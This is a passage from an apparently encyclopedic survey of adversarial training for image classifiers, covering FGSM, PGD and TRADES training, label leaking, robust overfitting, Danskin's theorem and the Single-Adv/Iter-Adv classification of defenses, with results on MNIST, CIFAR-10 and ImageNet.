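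The effect on robustness was far larger. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The retrained network was still confident in its mistakes, giving wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%, down from 97.6%. Both error rates were measured with FGSM, the same attack used to generate the training examples, so they show resistance to FGSM but not to iterative attacks, which were not tested.

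These results also differed from those of Szegedy and colleagues, who had reported the greatest benefit from perturbing the hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when hidden activations have no upper limit, training with such perturbations makes the activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. They concluded that it is usually better to perturb only the input.

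### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step adversarial training to an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, using 50 machines with a batch of 32 images on each. In every batch they replaced 16 clean images with adversarial versions. Their loss for a batch of *m* images, *k* of them adversarial, is

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\sum_{\text{adv}} L(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big)$$

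with λ = 0.3. The adversarial images thus carry about 23% of the total weight, compared with half in the MNIST experiments. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values by their average and spread across the current batch, and Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same batch.

Including a few adversarial images in each training batch greatly improves robustness to single-step attacks. With four per batch, accuracy under a single-step attack with a budget of 16 (on the 0–255 scale) rose from 29.7% to 65.8%, and clean accuracy did not fall. With 16 per batch, accuracy under attack was 75.4% and clean accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 78.2% clean accuracy for ordinary training. Replacing the whole batch with adversarial images added only 0.4 points of accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy to 76.3%.

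Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget at random for every training image, because networks trained with a fixed budget became robust only to that budget. They took the absolute value of draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at 16, so small budgets were more common than large ones. Later evidence supports this choice. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call "Epsilon Overfitting" in a CIFAR-10 network that had lost its robustness to iterative attacks during FGSM training with a fixed budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a budget of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255.

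The main ImageNet experiments did not train on FGSM examples as such. They used a single-step version of the least-likely-class attack:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{LL}}))$$

The step has a minus sign because it lowers the loss for the wrong class *y*<sub>LL</sub>, whereas FGSM raises the loss for the true class. The table gives the share of validation images that the network labelled correctly with its first choice. Accuracy on clean images differs slightly between attacks because the iterative results come from an earlier point in training.

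| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Single step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
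| BIM | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training closed most of the gap to clean accuracy under single-step attacks but barely helped against iterative ones. The retrained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under BIM. Retraining had made single gradient steps misleading but left most of the misclassified inputs near each image.

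Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 points, or by 0.6 points for a deeper network. On MNIST, it had improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, meaning it makes the training data harder to fit. This helps on a small dataset, where networks tend to memorise, but hurts on ImageNet, where even the best networks of the time made many errors on the training set. Larger networks also gained more robustness. With twice the usual number of filters, accuracy under single-step attacks came close to clean accuracy.

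Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples on ImageNet. They reported that it took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They thought that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later found that training on PGD examples did make networks resistant to iterative attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so iterative training does not fail in general.

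Kurakin and colleagues saw the poor transfer of iterative examples between networks as some indirect protection, because an attacker who cannot see a network's weights has to make examples on a substitute and hope they also fool the target. Between two ordinary Inception v3 networks, 56–58% of successful FGSM examples transferred at a budget of 16, but only 13–15% of those from the iterative least-likely-class attack did. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, showed that this protection is weaker when the substitute has had the same adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained by Kurakin's method correctly classified 55.8% of BIM examples made on an ordinary network, but only 28.5% of those made on another network trained the same way.

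### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples built with the true labels and found that it classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% under attack, depending on the perturbation size. They named this unexpected effect label leaking. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example built without it.

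FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. In a linear classifier with one set of weights for each class, the gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weights minus the weights of the true class. The FGSM change to a picture of a frog therefore contains a faint, negated copy of the "frog" weights. A network with more layers can learn to recognise this pattern and use it to classify the image as a frog without resisting the attack. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the effect to how simple and predictable the single step is. It disappeared when they tested with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied.

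They also re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked labels too, at most 79 of the 10,000 in the test set. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy.

Their remedy is to keep the true label out of the attack. For testing, they recommend replacing it with the label the network predicts. For training, they recommend a single step towards the least likely class or a random class, based on a comparison they ran after 90,000 training steps. The table gives accuracy under ordinary FGSM.

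| Training examples | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Single step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Single step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Label leaking inflates the second row, so it does not show that true labels make the best training examples. More surprisingly, the third row shows that training with the predicted label instead barely improved on no adversarial training, and Kurakin and colleagues do not explain why. *PixelDefend* (2017) still used predicted labels, with randomly drawn budgets, to adversarially train its networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

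*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejects the remedy, arguing that training needs strong attacks. In its experiments, FGSM did more damage than a step towards the least likely class or a random class, whether the network had been trained normally or on any of the three attacks. Label leaking was evidently too weak there to make FGSM the weakest attack.

Na and colleagues found that keeping true labels out of training does not always prevent the effect. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with steps towards the least likely class, using random budgets of up to 16. The network scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM with a budget of 16. It scored 9.2% under BIM with a budget of only 4, so its high FGSM accuracy did not indicate real robustness.

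Na and colleagues explain label leaking by the shape of the loss. They measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version. After adversarial training, this correlation fell quickly as the budget grew, and it was slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss, so a larger FGSM step can produce an easier image. This happens in the one-pixel example, where the loss peaks halfway and then falls. The gradients at FGSM images and at least-likely-class images stayed similar, which would explain why training on one affects the response to the other. Na and colleagues conclude that label leaking is a natural result of single-step adversarial training, whichever label the attack uses. The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive, because the negative correlation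 was small and averaged over 128 images. On ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM reaches clean accuracy at a budget of 8 but does not clearly exceed it (last two rows of the table above).

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, later tested directly whether a network can infer the label from the FGSM pattern. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples until their accuracy under PGD collapsed, then gave every image a random label and built its FGSM example from that label. A network classifying by image content should match the random label at most 10% of the time. The collapsed networks matched it more than 90% of the time with a budget of 16/255, and up to about 40% of the time with 8/255. In a collapsed network trained at 8/255, one first-layer channel had evidently specialised in recognising the attack, since removing it cut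 accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The random-label test supports the original account of Kurakin and colleagues, at least for networks that have collapsed. It also fits the curved loss that Na and colleagues measured, since a network that recognises the full-sized FGSM pattern has a low loss at the end of the step even if the loss is high partway along it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* adds that, after a collapse, transferring the patterns from certain images to other images makes the network much more likely to give the intended label.

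## Retraining on BIM and PGD examples

Training on iterative examples uses the same loop as FGSM-Adv but replaces the single gradient step with a BIM search (BIM-Adv) or a PGD search (PGD-Adv). Mądry and colleagues made iterative training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they presented PGD-Adv as an approximate solution to a single, well-defined problem.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

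$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over images *x* with labels *y*, and Δ is the box of permitted changes. In the inner maximisation, the attacker searches for the most damaging change for fixed weights. In the outer minimisation, the defender searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. The attacker moves second and knows the weights, so the defender has to prepare for every permitted change at once.

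A low enough worst-case loss rules out every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. If the highest loss in the box around an image is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the true class has a probability above one half throughout the box, so no permitted change can alter the label. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. An attack only finds a loss at or below it, so training on the attack's output minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the guarantee is lost. PGD usually gets closer to the maximum than FGSM does.

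Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to using the loss as a proxy for misclassification. Suppose one permitted change to an input gives a three-class network probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others, while another gives 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 and 0 for the others. The first change has the higher loss, 0.92 compared with 0.80, but only the second causes a misclassification. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first and miss the error.

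Optimising for the worst case goes back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) applied it to neural networks before Mądry and colleagues did. Both papers used a min-max objective and approximated the inner maximisation with a single gradient step. Their methods were close to FGSM-Adv, except that they trained only on the adversarial images.

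Huang and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. On MNIST, their network was 86.1% accurate under a single-step attack of length 1.5, compared with 72.4% for a network of the same size trained with Goodfellow's mixed loss. On CIFAR-10, their training raised accuracy under a weaker version of the attack from 41.6% to 49.2% but reduced clean accuracy from 87.8% to 83.8%.

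Shaham and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise slightly, from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10. Their retrained networks also correctly labelled 80% (MNIST) and 65% (CIFAR-10) of stored adversarial examples that had all fooled the original networks. This is a weak test because the examples were made to fool the original networks, not the retrained ones. Their tests with fresh examples used only FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square.

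### Danskin's theorem

Like FGSM-Adv, PGD-Adv treats the adversarial example as fixed when it computes the gradient with respect to the weights. But the worst-case perturbation depends on the weights, so a small step against this gradient might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which it does.

For a single image, let *g*(θ, δ) be the loss after the change δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all permitted changes. In the version that *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states, the set of permitted changes has to be compact, as the box is, and *g* has to be continuous with a continuous gradient in θ. The slope of φ in a direction *h* is then

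$$\varphi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\,\in\,\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where Δ*(θ) contains every change that reaches the maximum. If there is only one such change, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss with that change held fixed. A small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

A linear classifier illustrates this. For an image with label +1, the worst change is −ε·sign(*w*), which lowers the score to *w·x* + *b* − ε‖*w*‖₁. Differentiating this worst score with respect to *w* gives *x* − ε·sign(*w*), provided no weight is zero. This is the changed image, which is also the gradient of the score at that image when the change is held fixed. Ignoring how the attack changes with the weights therefore introduces no error for an infinitesimal step, as long as the attack has found the exact maximum.

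Neural networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. Huang and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that holds for almost all weights if the worst-case loss has a bounded slope. Mądry and colleagues similarly argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against any nonzero gradient taken at an exact maximum lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

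A gradient step on one worst-case example can raise the worst-case loss, even with only two weights. Suppose two changes to an image produce the losses 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂. At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1, so either change is a worst case. The gradient of the first loss is (2, 1), so a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to θ = (−0.2, −0.1). The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second, which is now the worst case, rises to 1.3. A smaller step would also raise the worst-case loss, but by less.

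Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can have the same effect unless the steps are tiny. If the second loss had started at 0.99, the same step would have raised it to 1.29. Near-ties may be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate loss peaks of similar height around each image.

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several adversarial examples per image and uses the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the two-weight example, this average is (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it lowers both losses to 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD-Adv. But PGD-Adv did better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that a text classifier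 trained with DDi scored 61.1% under one attack, but only 23.1% once the attack accounted for the classifier's extreme confidence.

The third problem is that PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with one weight θ, one input *x* = 0 with target 0, and the loss max(θ*x*, 0)². With a budget of 1 and θ = 1, the worst input is *x* = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. At *x* = 0, the gradients with respect to *x* and θ are both zero. BIM starts there and never moves, so training stops even though the worst-case loss is still 1. PGD escapes if its random starting point is positive but gets stuck if it is negative.

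*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maxima, but that version requires a smooth function, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Mądry and colleagues argue more modestly that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so a training step at least makes the network more robust within that region. The step may not correct errors elsewhere in the box.

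### One PGD-Adv update and its cost

With *k* attack steps, an update works as follows:

1. Run PGD on every image in the batch. Each of the *k* attack steps takes one forward pass to get the loss and one backward pass to get the pixel gradient.
2. Run the final images forward and backward once more, this time for the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights.

Each update on BIM or PGD examples made with *k* steps takes *k* + 1 forward-backward passes, compared with two for FGSM-Adv and one for ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which requires eight passes per update, and 40 steps on MNIST, which requires 41. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, an epoch of seven-step training takes 3,128 passes, compared with 391 for ordinary training. Running time also depends on the hardware and implementation.

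Mądry and colleagues trained only on the adversarial images. Adding the clean images to the loss would require another pass in PGD-Adv but not in BIM-Adv, whose first pass already processes them. Mądry and colleagues also used only one random start per update, because each image gets a new start the next time it appears in training.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. Ordinary training gave 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. PGD-Adv lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points and kept accuracy at 89.3% under their strongest attack.

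The trained MNIST network had learned a simple defense. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer just made three copies of the image with pixels below a threshold set to zero. A small change to a dark pixel has no effect if the pixel stays below the threshold. Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image. Robustness on MNIST may therefore depend partly on its images being nearly black and white, and this defense is not available for colour photographs.

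For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network (ResNet) with one with layers ten times wider. The table gives accuracy with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM-Adv | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD-Adv | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
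| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM-Adv | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD-Adv | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks classify FGSM examples almost perfectly, and even more accurately than clean images, which is a sign of label leaking. Under PGD, they misclassify every image. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM is a reasonable training attack at smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

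"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" stresses that robustness requires large networks, because a boundary that separates the boxes of allowed perturbations around data points is more complicated than one that separates only the points. The MNIST experiments began with a tiny network of two and four filters and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD examples predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points but clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Beyond a minimum size, the extra capacity mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training.

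The case for training on PGD examples rests on an experiment that restarted PGD from different random points. The loss dipped between the peaks PGD found, which confirms that they were separate. In networks trained with PGD-Adv, the peaks were much lower than in ordinary networks and still similar in height, with no outliers. The training loss on PGD examples also fell steadily, but this shows only that the network was getting better at resisting PGD.

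In a later, independent check, AutoAttack lowered the MNIST figure by less than one point, to 88.5%, and the CIFAR-10 figure by less than two, to 44.0%. On MNIST, its most damaging attack was the one that uses no gradients. The thresholds may explain this, since a pixel below all of them has a gradient of zero.

Attacks reduce accuracy less when the attacker cannot see the network's weights. The wide PGD-trained network correctly classified 64.2% of seven-step PGD examples made on a separately trained copy and 86.0% of those made on an ordinary network.

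### Clean accuracy and TRADES

PGD-Adv cost the wide CIFAR-10 network 7.9 points of clean accuracy, and the min-max objective has no setting for adjusting this exchange except the budget. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors under attack into two kinds. The network gets some images wrong without any attack, and it labels others correctly but so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind:

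$$L(f(x),\,y)\ +\ \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises changes in the network's output anywhere in the box, whether or not its prediction is correct, so the search for an adversarial example does not use the true label. The search must start from a small random change, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image. The clean image adds a pass to each update, bringing the total to about *k* + 2 passes.

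The constant β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained with β = 1 scored 88.6% on clean images and 49.1% under 20-step PGD. Training with β = 6 gave 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under PGD, though a later evaluation with AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy to 53.1%.

### Robust overfitting

Deep networks can usually train long after they fit their training data without losing clean test accuracy. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that networks trained with PGD-Adv do lose robust test accuracy. It peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. It is gradual, unlike catastrophic overfitting, and the network keeps much of its robustness.

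The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues found that PGD-Adv with early stopping matched almost all the improved methods published after it, including TRADES. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from the choice of when to stop training. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none did significantly better on its own than early stopping. Robey and colleagues see robust overfitting as a symptom of the min-max approach itself.

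Weight averaging is another remedy. It keeps a running average of the weights alongside the weights in training and uses the average as the final network. After each update,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Pan and Yao set τ to 0.9995, so the average mainly reflects the last 2,000 or so updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 at their batch size. Averaging smooths out weight fluctuations and needs no extra passes. In their benchmark, PGD-Adv's accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3% without averaging and 50.5% with it, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.4%. For both versions, they kept the weights that did best under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from this form of early stopping. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because they also state that they applied weight averaging to every method.

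Their results also show how much a short PGD test can overstate the robustness of a network trained on PGD examples. The two versions scored 48.4% and 55.1% under ten-step PGD, four to five points more than under AutoAttack.

### Early training on ImageNet

The extra passes take much more computation on ImageNet, and the first attempts needed large clusters. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) used 53 P100 graphics processors. They trained on a mixture of clean and PGD images and added a penalty on the difference between the network's raw scores, or logits, for an image and for its adversarial version. Like the second term of TRADES, this penalty encourages the network to give the same answer to both. They reported 27.9% accuracy under a PGD attack aimed at a specific wrong class with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defense.

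Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) re-evaluated this result in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They also noted that the method departs from the min-max objective by including clean images in the loss and by training on targeted attacks, which do not maximize the loss under the true label.

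Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that logit pairing can add some robustness when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two variants that need less computation and use no adversarial examples in training. These only made it harder for gradient-based attacks to find adversarial examples.

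Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) had more lasting success in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained large ResNets on 30-step PGD examples, which takes 31 passes per update, using 128 V100 graphics processors. Their best network scored 55.7% under the ten-step version of the targeted attack and 42.6% under the 2,000-step version. The layers they added to smooth the network's internal features contributed only about three points, and the rest came from adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues had blamed their own failure on network size. Xie and colleagues used larger networks but also trained without clean images, so their success does not show whether size was the reason.

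## The Single-Adv and Iter-Adv classes and how defenses are named

FGSM-Adv, BIM-Adv and PGD-Adv share a training loop and differ mainly in how they search for adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues use this difference to sort defenses into two classes. Single-Adv defenses retrain on single-step adversarial examples, and Iter-Adv defenses retrain on iterative ones.

The labels Single-Adv and Iter-Adv come from a four-page 2019 workshop paper, in which Liu and colleagues used them as abbreviations for two ways of training. Their 2020 preprint used the labels as names for classes of defenses. The final version, which added experiments on ImageNet, appeared in April 2021 at an ACM conference on data security and privacy. Earlier in 2019, in *ZK-GanDef*, the same three researchers had divided the field into "full knowledge" training, which uses adversarial examples, and "zero knowledge" training,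 which does not. Single-Adv and Iter-Adv are subdivisions of full-knowledge training.

In one place, the workshop paper's evaluation lists FGSM-Adv as an Iter-Adv method, alongside BIM(10)-Adv and BIM(30)-Adv. This contradicts the paper's own definition, since FGSM takes only one step, and is almost certainly a mistake. The same evaluation concludes that Single-Adv methods need far less training time than Iter-Adv methods, and FGSM-Adv was the fastest of the five methods tested. It took 17 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 56 for BIM(10)-Adv and 142 for BIM(30)-Adv. The 2020 preprint classifies FGSM-Adv as Single-Adv.

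### The naming rule

A defense's name consists of the name of the attack that supplies its training examples, the attack's parameters in brackets, and "-Adv". For example, BIM(10,30)-Adv trains on BIM(10,30) examples, and Madry(4,7)-Adv is PGD-Adv with the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues.

A defense's name does not include the perturbation budget, which can matter more than anything in the brackets. Liu and colleagues report that with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, even FGSM-Adv reaches over 49% accuracy on Madry examples, whereas Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks had zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

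The name also doesn't show what share of the training images are clean. In the workshop paper, FGSM-Adv and BIM-Adv train on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, whereas Mądry and colleagues used only adversarial images. The 2020 preprint is ambiguous because its equation for the weight update contains only the adversarial image, but its description of training mentions both clean and adversarial images. BIM-Adv and PGD-Adv may therefore differ in their share of clean images as well as in the random start.

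### Nine defenses compared

Several defenses in the table have names that do not follow the rule. Ensemble adversarial training, from Tramèr and colleagues, generates some of its adversarial examples on other networks. ATDA adds a domain adaptation loss, which pushes the network to treat clean and adversarial images alike. Free-Adv trains on each batch several times in a row, changing the same images further each time. SIM-Adv, proposed by Liu and colleagues, spreads an iterative attack over successive epochs.

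| Defense | Training attack | Gradient steps per weight update | Starting point of the attack | Training loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-Adv | FGSM | 1 | Clean image | Cross-entropy | Single-Adv |
| R+FGSM-Adv | R+FGSM | 1 | Clean image plus a random move of fixed size | Cross-entropy | Single-Adv |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Single-step attack on the current network or on a pre-trained one | 1, or none if computed in advance | Clean image | Cross-entropy | Single-Adv |
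| ATDA | FGSM | 1 | Clean image | Cross-entropy plus domain adaptation | Single-Adv |
| Free-Adv | Steps of the full budget | 1 | Result of the previous replay | Cross-entropy | Single-Adv |
| SIM-Adv | BIM steps, one per epoch | 1 | Result of the previous epoch, with regular resets to the clean image | Cross-entropy | Single-Adv |
| BIM-Adv | BIM | n2 | Clean image | Cross-entropy | Iter-Adv |
| PGD-Adv | PGD | n2 | Random point in the box | Cross-entropy | Iter-Adv |
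| TRADES | PGD on the KL divergence | n2 | Clean image plus a small random change | Cross-entropy on the clean image plus KL divergence | Iter-Adv |

Liu and colleagues do not discuss TRADES, but it belongs to Iter-Adv under their definition because it uses repeated gradient steps. Vivek B.S., Revanur and colleagues also count it as an iterative method in *Plug-And-Pipeline*.

Liu and colleagues describe R+FGSM-Adv as the single-step version of Madry-Adv, which is only roughly right. R+FGSM and Madry(1,1) both take one gradient step from a random start, but Madry(1,1) changes pixels more on average if the random moves are unrelated to the gradient. When R+FGSM uses half the budget ε on its random move, the two moves either add up or cancel, so about half the pixel values end at the edge of the budget and the other half return to their original values. Madry(1,1) starts anywhere within the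 budget and takes a full step of ε, so about half the pixel values end at the edge and the rest are spread evenly between the original value and the edge. The average change is half the budget for R+FGSM and three quarters for Madry(1,1).

### What the classes leave out

A defense's class is only a rough guide to how much computation it needs, because neither class specifies which network supplies the gradients. Ensemble adversarial training alternates between the network in training and pre-trained networks, picking one of the pre-trained networks at random for each batch. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the pre-trained networks' weights never change, so their gradients can be computed once for the whole dataset. Ensemble training then needs less computation per batch than FGSM-Adv. A defense could also store examples from a ten-step attack on a fixed network. It would belong to Iter-Adv,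 but once the examples were stored, its updates would need no attack steps.

A defense's class also doesn't depend on its loss. PGD-Adv and TRADES are both Iter-Adv, but PGD-Adv searches for a high loss under the true label, while TRADES searches for any large change in the network's output. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which adds a penalty to the loss, is also Iter-Adv. In Single-Adv, ATDA and FGSM-Adv use the same training attack and differ only in the loss.

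Some of the ImageNet results collected in *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggest that training data and network design can matter more than the number of attack steps. A ConvNeXt-T network with 28.6 million weights, trained with one PGD step, had a robust accuracy of 44.4% under a per-pixel limit. A Wide-ResNet-50-2 with 68.9 million weights, trained with three steps, had 38.1%. This shows that a Single-Adv network can be more robust than an Iter-Adv one, but not that one step is better than three, because the networks have different designs. The highest robust accuracy in the survey's comparison was 71.0%, for a vision transformer with about a billion weights. It was trained with two or three steps on data that included images from DataComp-1B, a very large collection from the web.

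Finally, the classes do not account for whether an adversarial perturbation carries over from one update to the next, which makes some defenses hard to place in either class.

### One step per update, many steps per image

In SIM(10,20)-Adv on MNIST, for example, a pixel that starts at 0.5 and whose gradient stays positive rises by one step of 0.03 to 0.53 in the first epoch, and the network trains on the resulting image. The second epoch starts from that image and raises the pixel to 0.56. The pixel reaches 0.80, the edge of the budget, by the tenth epoch and stays there through the twentieth. The method then returns to the clean image and starts again. BIM(10,20) would take the same twenty steps within a single update, with the weights fixed.

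The network's training image in the tenth epoch is thus the product of ten gradient steps, each taken at a different state of the network. SIM-Adv could be called iterative because each image accumulates steps across epochs, but Liu and colleagues classify it as Single-Adv because its attack runs for only one step per epoch. They classify Free-Adv as Single-Adv too. Their usage is consistent with counting the gradient steps between one weight update and the next.

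This choice affects one of their main claims, that SIM-Adv is the first Single-Adv method to efficiently resist iterative attacks when the attacker knows the weights. If the class depended on the steps used to make each image, SIM-Adv would be a form of Iter-Adv that takes less computation, and its resistance to iterative attacks would be less surprising.

Vivek B.S. and colleagues avoid a strict division by measuring the work with γ, the average number of backward passes needed to make adversarial examples for each clean image in a batch. FGSM-Adv has a γ of 1, and N-step PGD-Adv has a γ of N. The ImageNet training of Kurakin and colleagues, which altered 16 of the 32 images in each batch, has a γ of 0.5.

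A method that replays each batch N times also has a γ of N. Free-Adv with eight replays would therefore have a γ of 8, the same as eight-step PGD-Adv, while SIM-Adv would have a γ of 1. But Free-Adv updates the weights at every replay and divides the number of epochs by the number of replays, so its γ overstates its total computation.

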